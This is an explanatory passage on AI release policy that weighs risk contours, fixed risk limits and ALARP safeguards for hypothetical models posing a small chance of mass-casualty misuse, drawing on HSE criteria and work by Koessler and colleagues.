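Suppose model C would save 1,000 lives a year through faster medical research, but would add a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, an average of 10 deaths a year. Model D carries the same risk but saves 5 lives a year. Model E saves 100,000 lives a year but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing the attack, an average of 10,000 deaths a year. The table compares a contour that gives every life equal weight, a fixed limit of one in 100,000 on the yearly chance of the attack, and both rules together.

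| Rule | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contour alone | Release | Withhold | Release |
| Fixed limit alone | Release | Release | Withhold |
| Contour below the fixed limit | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

The contour alone allows model E, despite its very high risk of mass death, because the benefits are so large. The fixed limit alone allows model D, which does more harm than good. The combined rule rejects both models, and seems the best of the three for anyone who thinks some risks are too high whatever the benefit but still wants each release to be worthwhile.

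Model C passes all three rules, but that result depends on these numbers. It would fail the contour if the panel counted each death in a mass attack as more than 100 times as bad as an ordinary death. The Dutch formula, extended to 10 million deaths, implies that each is a million times as bad.

The fixed limit is just as sensitive. With a world population of about 8 billion, model C adds roughly a one-in-800-million chance of death per person each year, which is 800 times lower than the risk that HSE treats as broadly acceptable for an individual. But HSE also treats an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, it would be one in a billion a year for 10 million deaths. Model C's risk would be 1,000 times higher than that, so neither the fixed limit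 nor the combined rule would allow its release. HSE warns that this criterion may not be valid for very different types of risk, so a panel would have to choose its own.

The limit also has to cover more than one model. If developers released 100 models like C, the combined chance of an attack would be about one in 10,000 a year, even though each model passed separately. US space regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, according to Koessler and colleagues. AI regulators could similarly set a total risk limit for all models and divide it among developers.

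Even if model C passes, ALARP would require its developer to look for further safeguards. A filter that halved the chance of an attack would prevent an average of five deaths a year. The developer should add it even if it also blocked research that would have saved two lives. If it blocked research that would have saved 500, the loss would be grossly disproportionate, at least if every life has equal weight.

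### How strictly to apply the limit

Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For now, they want developers to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Exceeding a risk threshold could still require the developer, for example, to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release.

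This flexibility undermines one of Koessler and colleagues' own reasons for setting thresholds in advance, which is to stop companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A developer that treats its limit as one consideration among many can still do that. A sensible compromise would let developers use the contour as guidance below the limit, but allow only a regulator to approve a release above it, and require the reasons to be published. HSE's framework similarly allows exceptions. Under a limit of one in a billion, model C's developer would then have to persuade the regulator that saving 1,000 lives a year was an exceptional reason, or find safeguards that made an attack a thousand times less likely.
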